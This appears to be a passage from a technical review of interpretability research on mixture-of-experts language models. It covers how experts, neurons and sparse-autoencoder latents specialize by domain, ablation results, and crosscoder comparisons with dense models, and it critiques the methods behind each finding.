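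S = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), summed over the clusters.

An expert's specialization score is 0 if the expert resembles the layer's average and 1 if the two distributions have no cluster in common. Each expert gets one score for the tokens the router sends to it and another for the tokens its output promotes. The analysis across layers subtracts the score that an unspecialized expert would get by chance. The scores for promoted tokens are relied on only in middle and late layers, because reading words from an expert's output is unreliable early in the model.

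| Expert in OLMoE | Tokens received, 10 clusters | Tokens received, 5,000 clusters | Tokens promoted, 10 clusters | Tokens promoted, 5,000 clusters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 15, expert 17 (LaTeX brackets) | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Layer 14, expert 59 (role-playing games) | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Layer 9, expert 60 (pieces of Asian and African names) | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

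The first two experts receive a broad mix of tokens but promote a narrow set, so counting the tokens routed to them would not reveal their roles. The games expert mostly receives common words such as "and" or "of" but promotes game terms such as "raid" and "spell". The expert for names instead receives a selective set of tokens and promotes a varied one.

In late layers, the scores for promoted tokens were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues argue that broad subject specialists would score highly even with 10 clusters. But not all of the 10 clusters are subjects; one contains word stems such as "analys" and "walked". In their examples, clusters for economics and computing appear only when there are 1,000, so an economics expert could score low with 10.

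Finer clusters are also likely to raise the score somewhat for any expert, because splitting a cluster can never reduce the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two distributions. The games expert specializes in a subject, yet its scores rise in the same way as the bracket expert's. The scores are good evidence that late experts promote narrow sets of words, but they do not show whether a narrow set belongs to a task or to a small subject.

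### Which neurons matter for a domain

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* starts from domains instead of concepts and looks for the neurons that contribute most in each one. The researchers developed a measure called Routing-Aware Magnitude Profiling (RAMP). For neuron i in expert j it is

I = ‖w_i‖ · √(Σ [g_j(x) a_i(x)]²), summed over the tokens of a domain,

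where a_i is the neuron's activation and w_i is the direction in which it writes, its column of W_down. The gate weight g_j is zero when the router does not select the expert. If a neuron has an activation of 2 on four tokens, a gate weight of 0.5 and a column of length 3, it adds a vector of length 3 each time and scores √(4 × 9) = 6. With sixteen such tokens, it would score 12. A neuron can therefore rank highly because it contributes strongly or because the router often selects its expert.

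They applied RAMP to six models with nine groups of text. Eight groups were chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, each as running text and as multiple-choice questions, and the ninth was code. For each group, they split 128 documents into two halves and selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer, which is 4,096 of 65,536 in OLMoE. Two random selections of this size would share 6.25% of their neurons.

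| Model | Overlap within a group | Overlap between groups | Experts enriched for a group | Share of the group's exclusive neurons in them | Correlation with routing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.1% | 16.3% | 16.2% | 83.1% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66.2% | 19.5% | 13.6% | 83.0% | 0.57 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.4% | 19.3% | 13.4% | 83.4% | 0.57 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 69.7% | 18.7% | 18.1% | 83.3% | 0.65 |
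| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 57.8% | 15.2% | 23.3% | 66.4% | 0.37 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 74.3% | 23.7% | 17.5% | 72.4% | 0.64 |

Different documents from the same group thus relied on largely the same neurons, while documents from different groups mostly did not. Using the same experts explains only part of the overlap within a group. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the overlap between the two halves was 66%, but it would have been about 38% if each half had drawn the same number of neurons from each expert at random.

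Vocabulary explains only part of the difference. The researchers repeated the comparison using only the 6 to 11 different tokens that occur in all the groups. The overlap between groups rose, for example from 24% to 48% in OLMoE, so words the groups have in common account for some of the shared neurons. But the gap between the two kinds of overlap was still 37 to 43 percentage points, which means the same word activates different neurons in a medical text and in code.

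The groups differ in format as well as subject. The overlap between running text and multiple-choice questions on the same subject averaged 35% across models and selection sizes, compared with 61% within a single group of running text and 67% within a single group of questions. Much of the apparent specialization by domain therefore depends on the format of the text. Subject still matters, because groups with the same format but different subjects had far less overlap with each other than within themselves.

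### Mixed experts with preferences

The researchers next looked at where these neurons are, using only exclusive neurons, meaning those in the top set of exactly one group. They call an expert enriched for a group if that group makes up a larger share of the exclusive neurons in the expert than in the whole layer. For example, if medical neurons make up 10% of the exclusive neurons in a layer but 20 of the 40 in one expert, they are five times as common in that expert as in the layer.

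On average, 13–23% of experts were enriched for a given group, and these experts held 66–83% of the group's exclusive neurons. However, a neuron that matters for medicine in both formats is in two top sets, so it does not count as exclusive. The figures may therefore describe neurons for one format of a subject better than neurons for the subject as a whole.

Enrichment also correlated with the router's selections on new text. For each group, the researchers compared each expert's enrichment with how much more often the router selected it for that group than for the others. The median correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.67. (The range of 0.42–0.71 given in the introduction matches a version of the measure without gate weights.) Some correlation is expected because RAMP gives higher scores to neurons in frequently selected experts. When the researchers corrected for this by measuring the average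 contribution per token, the correlations fell to 0.16–0.38 but stayed positive in every model.

A router can select an expert more often for one domain than for others, even if most of the expert's tokens come from those other domains. Suppose one token in five is medical, and the router selects an expert for 20% of medical tokens and 10% of the rest. Of every 1,000 tokens, the expert receives 40 medical ones and 80 others. The router is twice as likely to select the expert for a medical token as for any other, but two thirds of the tokens the expert receives are not medical. Inside the expert, the medical tokens may depend mainly on one set of neurons and the other tokens on different sets.

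This explains how counts by domain can show clear preferences while the features that predict selection look mixed. It does not show whether the neurons are monosemantic, because a neuron that is important for only one of nine broad groups, such as medicine, could still respond to several unrelated medical concepts.

### Removing the neurons

RAMP, unlike the work of Herbst and colleagues, tested its findings with ablation. For each group, it set the top 10% of neurons in every layer to zero and tested the model on matching tasks. Without the code neurons, none of the six models solved more than 0.4% of the problems on either of two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, although Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had solved 96% and 92% before the ablation. With either set of mathematics neurons removed, the models solved at most 1.1% of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

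Removing a random 10% of neurons lowered scores by at most 16 percentage points. The targeted removal did more damage than random removal in 94 of 96 comparisons. Both exceptions involved a medical test on which Qwen1.5-MoE had answered "maybe" to nearly every question, so almost any change in its answers improved its score.

These results show that the models depend on these neurons, but not that the neurons are specialized. The sets include neurons that matter for many domains, and removing the largest contributors might hurt performance on any task. The researchers tested each ablated model only on tasks that matched the removed set. Testing mathematics after removing the code neurons would show whether the damage is specific, and removing only the exclusive neurons would be a stronger test.

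Some results do suggest specific effects. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, removing the neurons for Chinese running text lowered the score on C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam, from 84% to 77%, while removing those for Chinese multiple-choice questions lowered it to 37%. The model can therefore lose 10% of its neurons, all important for some text, and still do fairly well on a different format. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, however, both removals brought the score close to the 25% expected from guessing.

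### Changes during training

The neurons that matter for a domain keep changing during pretraining. The researchers followed OLMoE through 34 checkpoints (saved versions of the model) and the older OpenMoE through seven. They ranked all the neurons in a layer by importance and compared the rankings at neighbouring checkpoints. They did the same for experts, scoring each by the total importance of its neurons.

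| Comparison | Neuron rankings | Expert rankings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMoE, neighbouring checkpoints (median) | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| OpenMoE, neighbouring checkpoints (median) | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| OLMoE, first and last checkpoint (mean) | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| OpenMoE, first and last checkpoint (mean) | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Expert rankings changed less than neuron rankings from one checkpoint to the next, and the researchers warn that stable experts can hide changes in their neurons. The contrast is smaller than it appears in the first two rows. Expert rankings would tend to be steadier anyway, because summing over a thousand or more neurons evens out many small changes. Expert rankings also changed a great deal over all of pretraining.

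Changes in routing don't account for all of the reorganization. In 240 cases in OLMoE, at most 5% of the routing load moved between experts, but the correlation between neuron rankings was below 0.90. On other documents, 209 of these cases met both criteria again.

After 20 billion of OLMoE's roughly 5 trillion training tokens, documents from the same group already shared far more of their important neurons than documents from different groups. Later training largely kept this separation between domains but changed which neurons were important for each one.

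Post-training had much less effect. The largest change came with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. The median correlation between neuron rankings before and after this step was 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella, another open MoE model. In the later stages, which included training on preferences between answers, the median correlation was above 0.997 in both models.

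## Which experts produce each feature in a layer's output

An expert's neurons affect the rest of the model only through the layer's output, which is the sum of the selected experts' contributions. Zhuo and colleagues at ByteDance Seed trained SAEs on this sum in Qwen3-30B-A3B and traced each latent back to the experts that produced it. They concluded that most latents come mainly from one or two experts, and that most experts' latents concentrate on a few themes, often narrower than "code" or "mathematics". The evidence for themes is stronger, because the method could partly explain why latents appear to come from so few experts.

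### Splitting a latent among experts

The layer's output is the sum of the selected experts' outputs u_j, each multiplied by its gate weight g_j. The value of an active latent i is therefore exactly its encoder bias plus one term, g_j (w_i · u_j), for each selected expert j, where w_i is the latent's encoder direction.

Suppose the router selects experts A and B with gate weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the dot product w_i · u_j is 1 for A and 4 for B. A contributes 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and B contributes 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. B supplies 63% of the total of 1.9, although its gate weight is less than half of A's.

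Zhuo and colleagues describe an expert's general role by averaging over many tokens. On each token where a latent is active, they set negative contributions to zero and divide the others by their total, leaving out the bias. They average these shares over 1.5 billion tokens and rescale them so that the values for each latent add up to 1 over all 128 experts. The rescaled value, called the contribution fraction of expert j to latent i, is in effect the expert's average share over the tokens on which the latent is active, with each token counted equally regardless of how strong the latent is.

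An expert dominates a latent if its contribution fraction is at least 0.2, and the latents it dominates form its dominant set. Suppose the latent in the example is also active on one other token, for which the router selects neither A nor B and expert C makes the entire contribution. The fractions are then 0.18 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.50 for C, so B and C dominate the latent but A does not.

### One or two experts per latent

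Zhuo and colleagues trained separate SAEs for layers 4, 30 and 46 of the 48-layer model. Each SAE has 1,048,576 latents, with up to 100 active per token. The table shows the overlap between dominant sets, measured by Jaccard similarity.

| | Layer 4 | Layer 30 | Layer 46 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latents with no dominant expert | 7.0% | 13.6% | 3.7% |
| Latents with one | 57.4% | 62.1% | 56.7% |
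| Latents with two | 32.5% | 23.0% | 36.0% |
| Average size of a dominant set | 10,786 | 9,170 | 11,439 |
| Median overlap between two experts' sets | 0.00011 | 0.00010 | 0.00014 |
| Largest overlap | 0.138 | 0.098 | 0.317 |
| Pairs of experts with no latent in common | 37.8% | 40.5% | 37.5% |
| Variance the SAE leaves unexplained | 12.6% | 25.1% | 7.6% |

On average, 46–59% of the latents in an expert's dominant set are in no other expert's set. Every expert dominates at least 83 latents. The ten experts with the largest sets account for 20–30% of all links between experts and latents, so no small group dominates a whole layer.

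Few latents have more than one dominant expert, so the average overlap between experts' sets is bound to be low. At layer 30, the shared latents are concentrated in a small share of expert pairs. The tenth of pairs with the most overlap account for 78.5% of them, and two fifths of pairs have none. If the shared latents were spread evenly, every pair would have about 35 in common.

A high gate weight increases all of an expert's contributions, so uneven gate weights could produce this concentration even if no expert specialized in particular latents. Zhuo and colleagues checked this by ranking the eight selected experts on each token, once by gate weight and once by their share of each active latent. At layer 30, the largest gate weight averaged 0.231 and the smallest 0.074, while the largest share of a latent averaged 0.512 and the smallest 0.005. They conclude that the concentration is not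 an artefact of the routing.

A token may still need many experts even if one expert supplies most of each latent, because different experts can dominate different latents. *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (2026) tested the instruction-tuned version of the same model with fewer active experts. The model's average score on eleven tests fell from 67.5 with eight experts to 62.1 with four and 22.7 with two.

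### Experts for Java, web pages and geometry

To find out what the dominant sets contain, Zhuo and colleagues sampled up to 2,000 latents from each expert's set at layer 30. They used GPT-5.5 to describe each latent from ten passages that activated it and from the words it made more or less likely. For four experts, they then used GPT-5.5 to judge how many of the descriptions fitted a theme. The baseline is the share of 2,000 latents from the other 127 experts whose descriptions fitted the theme.

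| Expert | Theme | Share of its latents | Share among other experts' latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

Expert 50's latents include "Java import statements" and "ButterKnife Android imports", while those of expert 57 involve HTML, CSS and JavaScript. This is the study's best evidence that experts specialize in what they write. The other experts' latents went through the same steps, so a lenient judge would have raised the shares in both columns. However, the researchers chose these four experts as examples and report no shares for the other 124.

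A high share also doesn't mean that an expert produces most of the latents for its theme. If all the dominant sets were the same size, the other 127 experts would together have about 2.4 Java latents for every 0.87 in expert 50 (127 × 0.019 = 2.4), so expert 50 would have only about a quarter of the total. The true fraction could be higher, because the judge may have wrongly counted some of the 1.9% as Java. But at least one other expert, which GPT-5.5 labelled "Chinese Java source code and technical documentation", has a related role.

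### Eleven domains and some odd combinations

Zhuo and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 label each expert using the most common words in its latents' descriptions, then group the 128 labels into domains. It produced eleven domains. Computing has 28 experts, text form (such as punctuation and document layout) has 21, mathematics and reasoning has 20, and applied science has 18. The other seven have between four and eight each. Art appears in only one label, "animals and classical arts".

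Three of the domains (text form, language, and entities and identifiers) are not subjects, and together they include 36 experts. The grouping of experts into domains is consistent with the overlap between their dominant sets. Of the 20 pairs of experts whose dominant sets overlap most, 19 are within one domain, compared with 12.8% of all pairs.

The researchers suggest that computing and mathematics have so many experts because they made up much of the model's training data, though Qwen's developers have not disclosed the mixture. Another possible cause is the SAE's training data, a quarter of which came from a dataset of written-out reasoning and an eighth from instruction-following examples. This may have led the SAE to learn more latents for code and mathematics. In the grouping prompt, the researchers also told GPT-5.5 to prefer one large group with a general name to several small ones,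 so the sizes of the domains depend partly on where it drew the boundaries.

Some experts have no single theme. Expert 72 has latents about algorithms and data structures and others about exercise and health, and its label is "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness". Neither theme is apparent from the words the router sends to it, because the most prominent are "the", "and" and "of". Other such labels include "Python competitive programming and Star Wars", "Christian theology and role-playing game mechanics" and "mechanical engineering specifications and botanical morphology".

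About a dozen of the 128 labels combine themes as unrelated as these. The real number of mixed experts may be higher, because GPT-5.5 had to keep each label to nine words or fewer and drop lighter themes that did not fit. The domain counts don't show the mixtures either. Expert 72, for example, counts only as a computing expert.

### Narrow latents tend to have dominant experts

An expert generally dominates a latent only if it supplies a large share of it on individual tokens, and does so on many of the tokens where the latent is active. A very large dictionary makes this consistency across tokens easier to achieve. With 100 of 1,048,576 latents active per token, the average latent is active on only about one token in 10,500. One of expert 72's latents, for example, responds only to the operator "<=" in a binary search loop. The tokens that activate such a specific latent have similar hidden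 states, so the router tends to send them to the same experts.

The number of latents with a dominant expert depends partly on how finely the SAE divides the text. Suppose the experts' shares on every token match the averages at layer 30, with 0.512 for the largest and 0.185 for the second. A latent that is active on one kind of token, always with the same experts in the same order, has one dominant expert. A broader latent might be active equally often on ten kinds of token, each with a different set of experts. Its highest average share is only 0.05, so it has no dominant expert, even though the contributions on each token are just as concentrated.

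The large shares on individual tokens may also be partly due to chance, because a latent is counted only on tokens where its value is high enough to survive TopK. For example, a direction might favour no expert, with each expert's contribution drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation proportional to its gate weight. Among tokens with the same high total, each expert's expected contribution would then be proportional to the square of its gate weight.

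With the average gate weights at layer 30, the expert with the highest gate weight would supply about 37% of the total, compared with its 23% share of the gate weight. The top share would be slightly higher if the experts were sorted by contribution, as in the study. The measured share of 51% is higher than this, so the latents probably do favour particular experts, but less strongly than the comparison with gate weights alone suggests.

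Neither effect explains the themes. If the router divided Java tokens among the experts arbitrarily, each narrow Java latent might still have a dominant expert, but that expert would vary from latent to latent. Instead, 87% of the latents in Expert 50's set concern Java.

### How the measurement affects the result

An expert contributes nothing on tokens for which the router does not select it. To reach a contribution fraction of 0.2, it must therefore be selected for at least 20% of the tokens where the latent is active, more than three times the average selection rate of 6.25% for an expert in this model. An expert that the router selects often can reach the threshold without any special relation to a latent. If the router selected it for half of all tokens, and it supplied 40% of every active latent on those tokens, it would dominate latents on every subject. Zhuo and colleagues do not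 report whether the experts with large dominant sets are also those the router selects most.

For broad domains, counting how often an expert is selected seems to work almost as well as measuring how much it contributes. *UMoE* (2026) compares ways to rank the same model's experts by their relevance to mathematics before fine-tuning. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 4.8 points higher on mathematics when experts were ranked by selection frequency, and 5.2 points higher when they were ranked by the size of their gate-weighted output. The main advantage of the SAE method is therefore that it can show which features an expert writes within a domain.

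Setting negative contributions to zero can hide experts that suppress a latent. Suppose three experts contribute 3, −2.5 and 0.5, for a total of 1. The first expert's share is 3/3.5, or 86%. The second has a share of zero, although the latent's value would be 3.5 without it. The researchers set negative contributions aside because statistics about suppression would be biased by leaving out latents that an expert suppresses completely, which are no longer active. They report that an average of 1.3 to 2.1 of the eight experts contribute negatively, depending on the layer, but they do not report how large these contributions are.

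Feature splitting is a more serious problem for the theme shares. An SAE with a large dictionary can split one model feature into many narrow latents. If an expert wrote one feature for Java and one for spices, and the SAE split them into 900 and 100 latents, the expert would appear to be 90% devoted to Java. The researchers acknowledge feature splitting as a limitation. Weighting each latent by how often and how strongly it is active would reduce the problem, since splitting a feature does not increase its total activity.

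The word "dominates" also suggests more than the threshold of 0.2 requires. An expert can dominate a latent while supplying only 21% of its activation, with the other 79% spread over many experts. The researchers justify the threshold by comparing it with 1/128, each expert's share if all of them contributed equally. But for a latent whose tokens always go to the same eight experts, an equal share would be 1/8, or 0.125, which is much closer to the threshold. They report no results for other thresholds, so it is unclear how much the number of dominant experts per latent depends on this choice.

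### Missing baselines

The layer's output along any direction can be split exactly among the experts, so it would be useful to compare the features with random directions. Zhuo and colleagues did not do this, and they did not repeat the analysis with a smaller dictionary. These tests would show how much of the concentration comes from the size of the dictionary and the selection of high values.

Other research suggests that such baselines can do surprisingly well. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some parts kept at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on a standard measure of how well descriptions fit the latents, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. They also tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. When some features were much rarer than others, even the best type of SAE, TopK, recovered only 43%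 of all the features, mostly the frequent ones. Zhuo and colleagues also used TopK, but the average latent in their dictionary is rare.

The problem extends beyond random SAE directions. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights often had description scores similar to those for trained models. A convincing description of a latent is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the corresponding feature.

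This matters less for the claim that experts differ by theme. If random directions gave expert 50 just as many Java descriptions, its output would still be distinctively related to Java, but the result would no longer show that the expert produces particular features of the model. An untrained version of Qwen3-30B-A3B would be another useful control, because a random router also tends to send similar hidden states to the same experts.

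### What ablation could add

Zhuo and colleagues hypothesize that removing an expert would mainly affect the latents it dominates, but they leave testing this to future work. For the layer's own output, the exact split almost guarantees it. In the example with gate weights of 0.7 and 0.3, removing B lowers the latent from 1.9 to 0.7, or to 1.0 if A's gate weight then rises to 1 (ignoring the bias). The harder question is whether the model's predictions would change as the expert's theme suggests.

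An earlier study of attention layers, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), shows how to test this. The study divided latents among attention heads, the parallel components whose outputs an attention layer combines. From the ten latents most closely linked to each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, it estimated that about 90% of the heads had several unrelated roles. One head seemed both to copy digits and to complete web addresses. The researchers confirmed this without the SAE by switching off each head in that layer, and found that removing this one increased the prediction error most on both tasks. A similar test of expert 72 would use texts about algorithms, about fitness and about neither.

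The texts about neither topic would be essential, because some experts matter whatever the topic. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing three experts, from layers 1 to 3 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, made the model repeat itself and lose its ability to reason. The most influential experts were largely the same for general text, Chinese, mathematics and code.

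An expert can also be closely associated with one kind of input without being necessary for processing it. *Lit Up but Not Needed* (2026) tested this in models that process both images and text. In Gemma-4-26B-A4B, removing 123 experts specific to images lowered the average score on five tests by 1.0 point, the same as removing 123 random experts. Removing experts that were important for images but also used for text lowered it by 13.5 points. Similarly, Expert 50 might write many Java latents that the model does not need.

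### Writing features and being selected by them

Lasy and colleagues found that the latents that best predict an expert's selection come from many topics, while another study found an expert whose latents are 87% about Java. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies measure different things, on different models and with different dictionaries.

| | Lasy and colleagues | Zhuo and colleagues |
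| --- | --- | --- |
| What the SAE reconstructs | Residual stream before attention | Output of the MoE layer |
| Link between latent and expert | Effect on the router's choice | Share of the latent's value |
| Models | gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Experts per layer | 32 and 64 | 128 |
| Average latent is active on | 1 token in 1,024 | about 1 token in 10,500 |
| Latents compared per expert | The 20 with the most effect | Up to 2,000, drawn at random |
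| Can experts have a latent in common? | No | Yes |

Both studies find that broad subjects such as "code" are too coarse to describe experts, and both find more coherence than in their random baselines. Both also find experts that each have unrelated roles, such as expert 72, whose roles include algorithms and fitness. Although Lasy and colleagues found little preference for particular sources of text overall, a few of the experts they picked at random were selected unusually often for sources such as GitHub or ArXiv.

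Some of the disagreement comes from how they measure coherence, because an expert can have many topic clusters even when most of its latents share a theme. Lasy and colleagues counted the topic clusters among an expert's 20 latents and found about eleven. In a sample of 20 latents from expert 50's dominant set, about 17 would concern Java. If those 17 formed one cluster, the count would be at most about four, since the other three latents could add only one cluster each. But if imports, databases and Android screens were separate clusters, the count could easily reach eleven.

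The studies also weight common and rare latents differently. Lasy and colleagues rank latents by their average effect over all the tokens an expert receives, which favours latents that are often active. In a dominant set, a latent for a rare Java library counts as much as one for commas. Even if the router sent every Java token to expert 50, most of the expert's tokens could still be about other things. The latents that most affect its selection could then cover many topics, even though most of the latents it dominates are about Java.

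This would fit Lasy and colleagues' claim that a subject can be a small fraction of an expert's work even if the expert is often active on it. The dominant sets reveal little about what expert 50 does on its other tokens. It might add small amounts to many latents on those tokens without reaching the threshold for any of them.

The models may also differ. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* applies one method to both Qwen3-30B-A3B and OLMoE. Some experts are enriched in neurons for a particular group of texts, such as medicine or code. Their combined share of the router's selections was higher for that group than for the others, by 26 percentage points in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 13.5 points in OLMoE. Experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B therefore seem more selective by domain, which could account for some of the contrast. The comparison did not include gpt-oss-20b.

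Expert 50 conflicts with the strongest version of superposed specialization, in which an expert's features are no more related than chance. The router must select this expert on at least a fifth of the tokens where each of its latents is active, and most of those latents concern Java, so the selection must depend on Java to some extent. To find out whether many unrelated features also lead the router to select expert 50, researchers would need to train one SAE on the router's input and another on the layer's output, in the same layer of the same model, and compare the latents associated with the expert in each.

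## Whether mixture-of-experts and dense models learn the same features

A dense model also has to handle Java, spices and school arithmetic, so it might represent much the same features as an MoE model and only process them differently. Herbst and colleagues found that experts' neurons recognized given concepts more cleanly than dense neurons did. This doesn't establish that the features differ, because the same feature can line up with one neuron in one model and involve fifty in another. Comparing the features themselves requires a method that doesn't depend on neurons.

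### What a fair comparison needs

The two models should be trained on the same text, because a model trained without Java code will lack Java features whatever its architecture. They should also use the same tokenizer, so that researchers can compare them token by token.

Matching the sizes of MoE and dense models is harder. If both have the same number of active parameters, they use about the same computation per token, but the MoE model has more parameters in total and could represent more features for that reason alone. If both have the same total number of parameters, the dense model uses far more computation per token. Researchers can study the effect of routing at a fixed amount of computation by matching active parameters, or at a fixed model size by matching total parameters.

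The SAEs should also have dictionaries of the same size, because feature splitting affects any count of latents, and they should take their inputs from corresponding points in the two models. Both kinds of model have a residual stream, and the output of an MoE layer corresponds to the output of a dense feed-forward layer, but the neurons inside an expert have no exact counterpart in a dense model.

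Finally, researchers need a measure of similarity and a baseline for it. Even two dense models that differ only in their random starting weights won't have identical latents, so researchers should expect some mismatch between an MoE model and a dense one.

### Matching latents by when they are active

One way to compare latents is to run both models on the same text and look for pairs that are active on the same tokens. If a and b are the activations of two latents, and ā and b̄ are their averages, the Pearson correlation is

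r = Σ (a_t − ā)(b_t − b̄) / √(Σ (a_t − ā)² · Σ (b_t − b̄)²), summed over tokens t.

Suppose a latent in one model has activations of 0, 0, 2 and 4 on four tokens. A latent in the other model with activations of 0, 0, 1 and 2 has a correlation of 1 with it, although its activations are half as large. A latent with 0, 0, 4 and 2 is active on the same two tokens but with the two values swapped, and its correlation is 0.64. Correlation does not depend on the latents' directions, which is an advantage because two separately trained models need not use the same direction for the same feature.

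*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2024) used this method to compare Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a Mamba model of similar size, which has no attention heads. Both models used the same tokenizer and were trained on the Pile. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after every layer of each model. For each Pythia latent, they then found the highest correlation with any Mamba latent over 1 million tokens.

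They ran the same search on two other sets of latents to see how much mismatch arises without a change of architecture.

| Where the researchers looked for matches to Pythia's latents | What differs | Average best correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New SAEs on the same Pythia model | SAE training | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model with another random seed | SAE training, the model's starting weights and the order of its data | 0.76 |
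| SAEs on Mamba | All of these and the architecture | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did. For more than 60% of Pythia's latents, the best match in Mamba was about as good as the best match in the other Pythia model. Neurons, in contrast, showed almost no similarity between Pythia and Mamba.

The true gap may be slightly larger than 0.02. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, so each Pythia latent had 589,824 possible matches in Mamba but only 294,912 in the other Pythia model. Having more possible matches tends to raise the highest correlation found.

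The average also hides differences between kinds of latent. The latents in pairs with correlations near 1 were mostly simple, such as those for a single word, a suffix or a punctuation mark. More complex latents usually had best correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and most latents with best correlations below about 0.2 had no clear meaning. Two models could therefore have a high average even if they agreed closely on punctuation but much less on abstract topics.

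Wang, Ge and colleagues repeated the test with RWKV, another alternative to the transformer, and reached the same conclusion. They did not test an MoE model. Their result still makes large differences between MoE and dense features less likely, because replacing attention is arguably a bigger change than splitting the feed-forward layers. But the models they tested were small, and an MoE model might differ mainly in the rare or complex features that this method matches least reliably.

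### The crosscoder

A crosscoder looks for common features while it is learning the dictionary, instead of matching two finished dictionaries afterwards. It reads the activations of both models on the same token, x_A and x_B, and computes a single set of latent activations f_i. Each latent has two dictionary vectors, one for each model, and the crosscoder rebuilds the activations as

x̂_A = Σ f_i D_i^A and x̂_B = Σ f_i D_i^B.

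In the basic version, training minimizes

‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ Σ f_i (‖D_i^A‖ + ‖D_i^B‖).

The last term penalizes active latents in proportion to the lengths of their vectors. If a latent helps rebuild only model A's activations, training can reduce the penalty by shrinking D_i^B towards zero. Researchers can therefore compare the lengths of the two vectors to see whether a latent belongs to one model or both.

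In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) applied this tool to an MoE model and a dense model, each with five layers and the same number of active parameters. They trained both from scratch on about 1 billion tokens, divided equally among scientific papers, code and simple English stories. The crosscoder read the output of each model's third layer.

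They sorted the latents with the score

Δ = ½ [(‖D_i^dense‖ − ‖D_i^MoE‖) / max(‖D_i^dense‖, ‖D_i^MoE‖) + 1],

which is 0.5 if the two vectors have the same length, 0 if only the MoE vector remains and 1 if only the dense vector remains. They called a latent MoE-only below 0.3 and dense-only above 0.7.

| Group | Latents | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared | 18,940 | 82% |
| Dense-only | 3,226 | 14% |
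| MoE-only | 910 | 4% |

The crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance in the activations. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati conclude that the MoE model learned fewer features of its own than the dense model, and that its features were more specialized. The counts are clear, but they don't fully support either conclusion.

### Different directions for the same feature

The researchers first trained a basic crosscoder. It classified many latents as shared even though the two dictionary vectors of each latent were almost at right angles (a cosine similarity near zero). They took this as a sign that the crosscoder was overestimating what the models had in common.

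The basic crosscoder may have been correct, since we would expect right angles if the latents were shared. The coordinates of a residual stream are largely arbitrary. In principle, one could rotate all the vectors in a model and adjust its weights to match, and the model would make the same predictions. Two models with different starting weights will therefore usually represent a feature such as "this is Java code" in unrelated directions, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly at right angles.

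To fix the supposed problem, the researchers designated some latents as shared in advance and forced each one to use the same dictionary vector for both models. Each of these latents therefore has a cosine similarity of 1 and a score of 0.5, so it counts as shared whatever it represents. The researchers don't state how many of the 18,940 latents they designated this way.

Requiring some latents to use the same vector for both models can make a crosscoder use two latents for one feature. Suppose a feature has the direction (1, 0) in the dense model and (0, 1) in the MoE model. A basic crosscoder can represent it exactly with one latent. If that latent must use a single vector for both models, the best vector is (0.5, 0.5), which matches neither direction. A second latent can correct this by adding (0.5, −0.5) in the dense model and (−0.5, 0.5) in the MoE model, so that together the two latents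 reconstruct both activations exactly. Both latents count as shared, even though the second latent's vectors point in opposite directions.

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati found such latents. Apart from the designated ones, the shared latents did not have similar vectors in the two models, and some had a cosine similarity of about −1. Separately trained models would be very unlikely to represent a feature in almost exactly opposite directions by chance. Corrections like the one in the example are a more likely explanation, though nobody has tested this. If such corrections are common, the models share fewer features than the number of shared latents suggests.

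### How far the counts depend on settings

The designated latents have a lower sparsity penalty than the others, which encourages the crosscoder to use them for whatever the two models have in common. Earlier work comparing models with their own fine-tuned versions set this penalty at 10–20% of the penalty on the other latents. That ratio gave poor reconstruction when comparing MoE and dense models, so the researchers raised it to about 70%. They also varied the number of designated latents. Both choices affect how many latents fall into each group, but the paper gives counts for only one combination.

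The cut-offs matter too. A latent counts as "dense-only" if its score is above 0.7, which means its MoE vector is less than 60% as long as its dense vector. Such a latent may still contribute a good deal to the MoE model's activations. In comparisons of fine-tuned models, the scores usually form three separate peaks, so the exact cut-offs make little difference. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati found no clear peaks, so moving the cut-offs could change their counts substantially.

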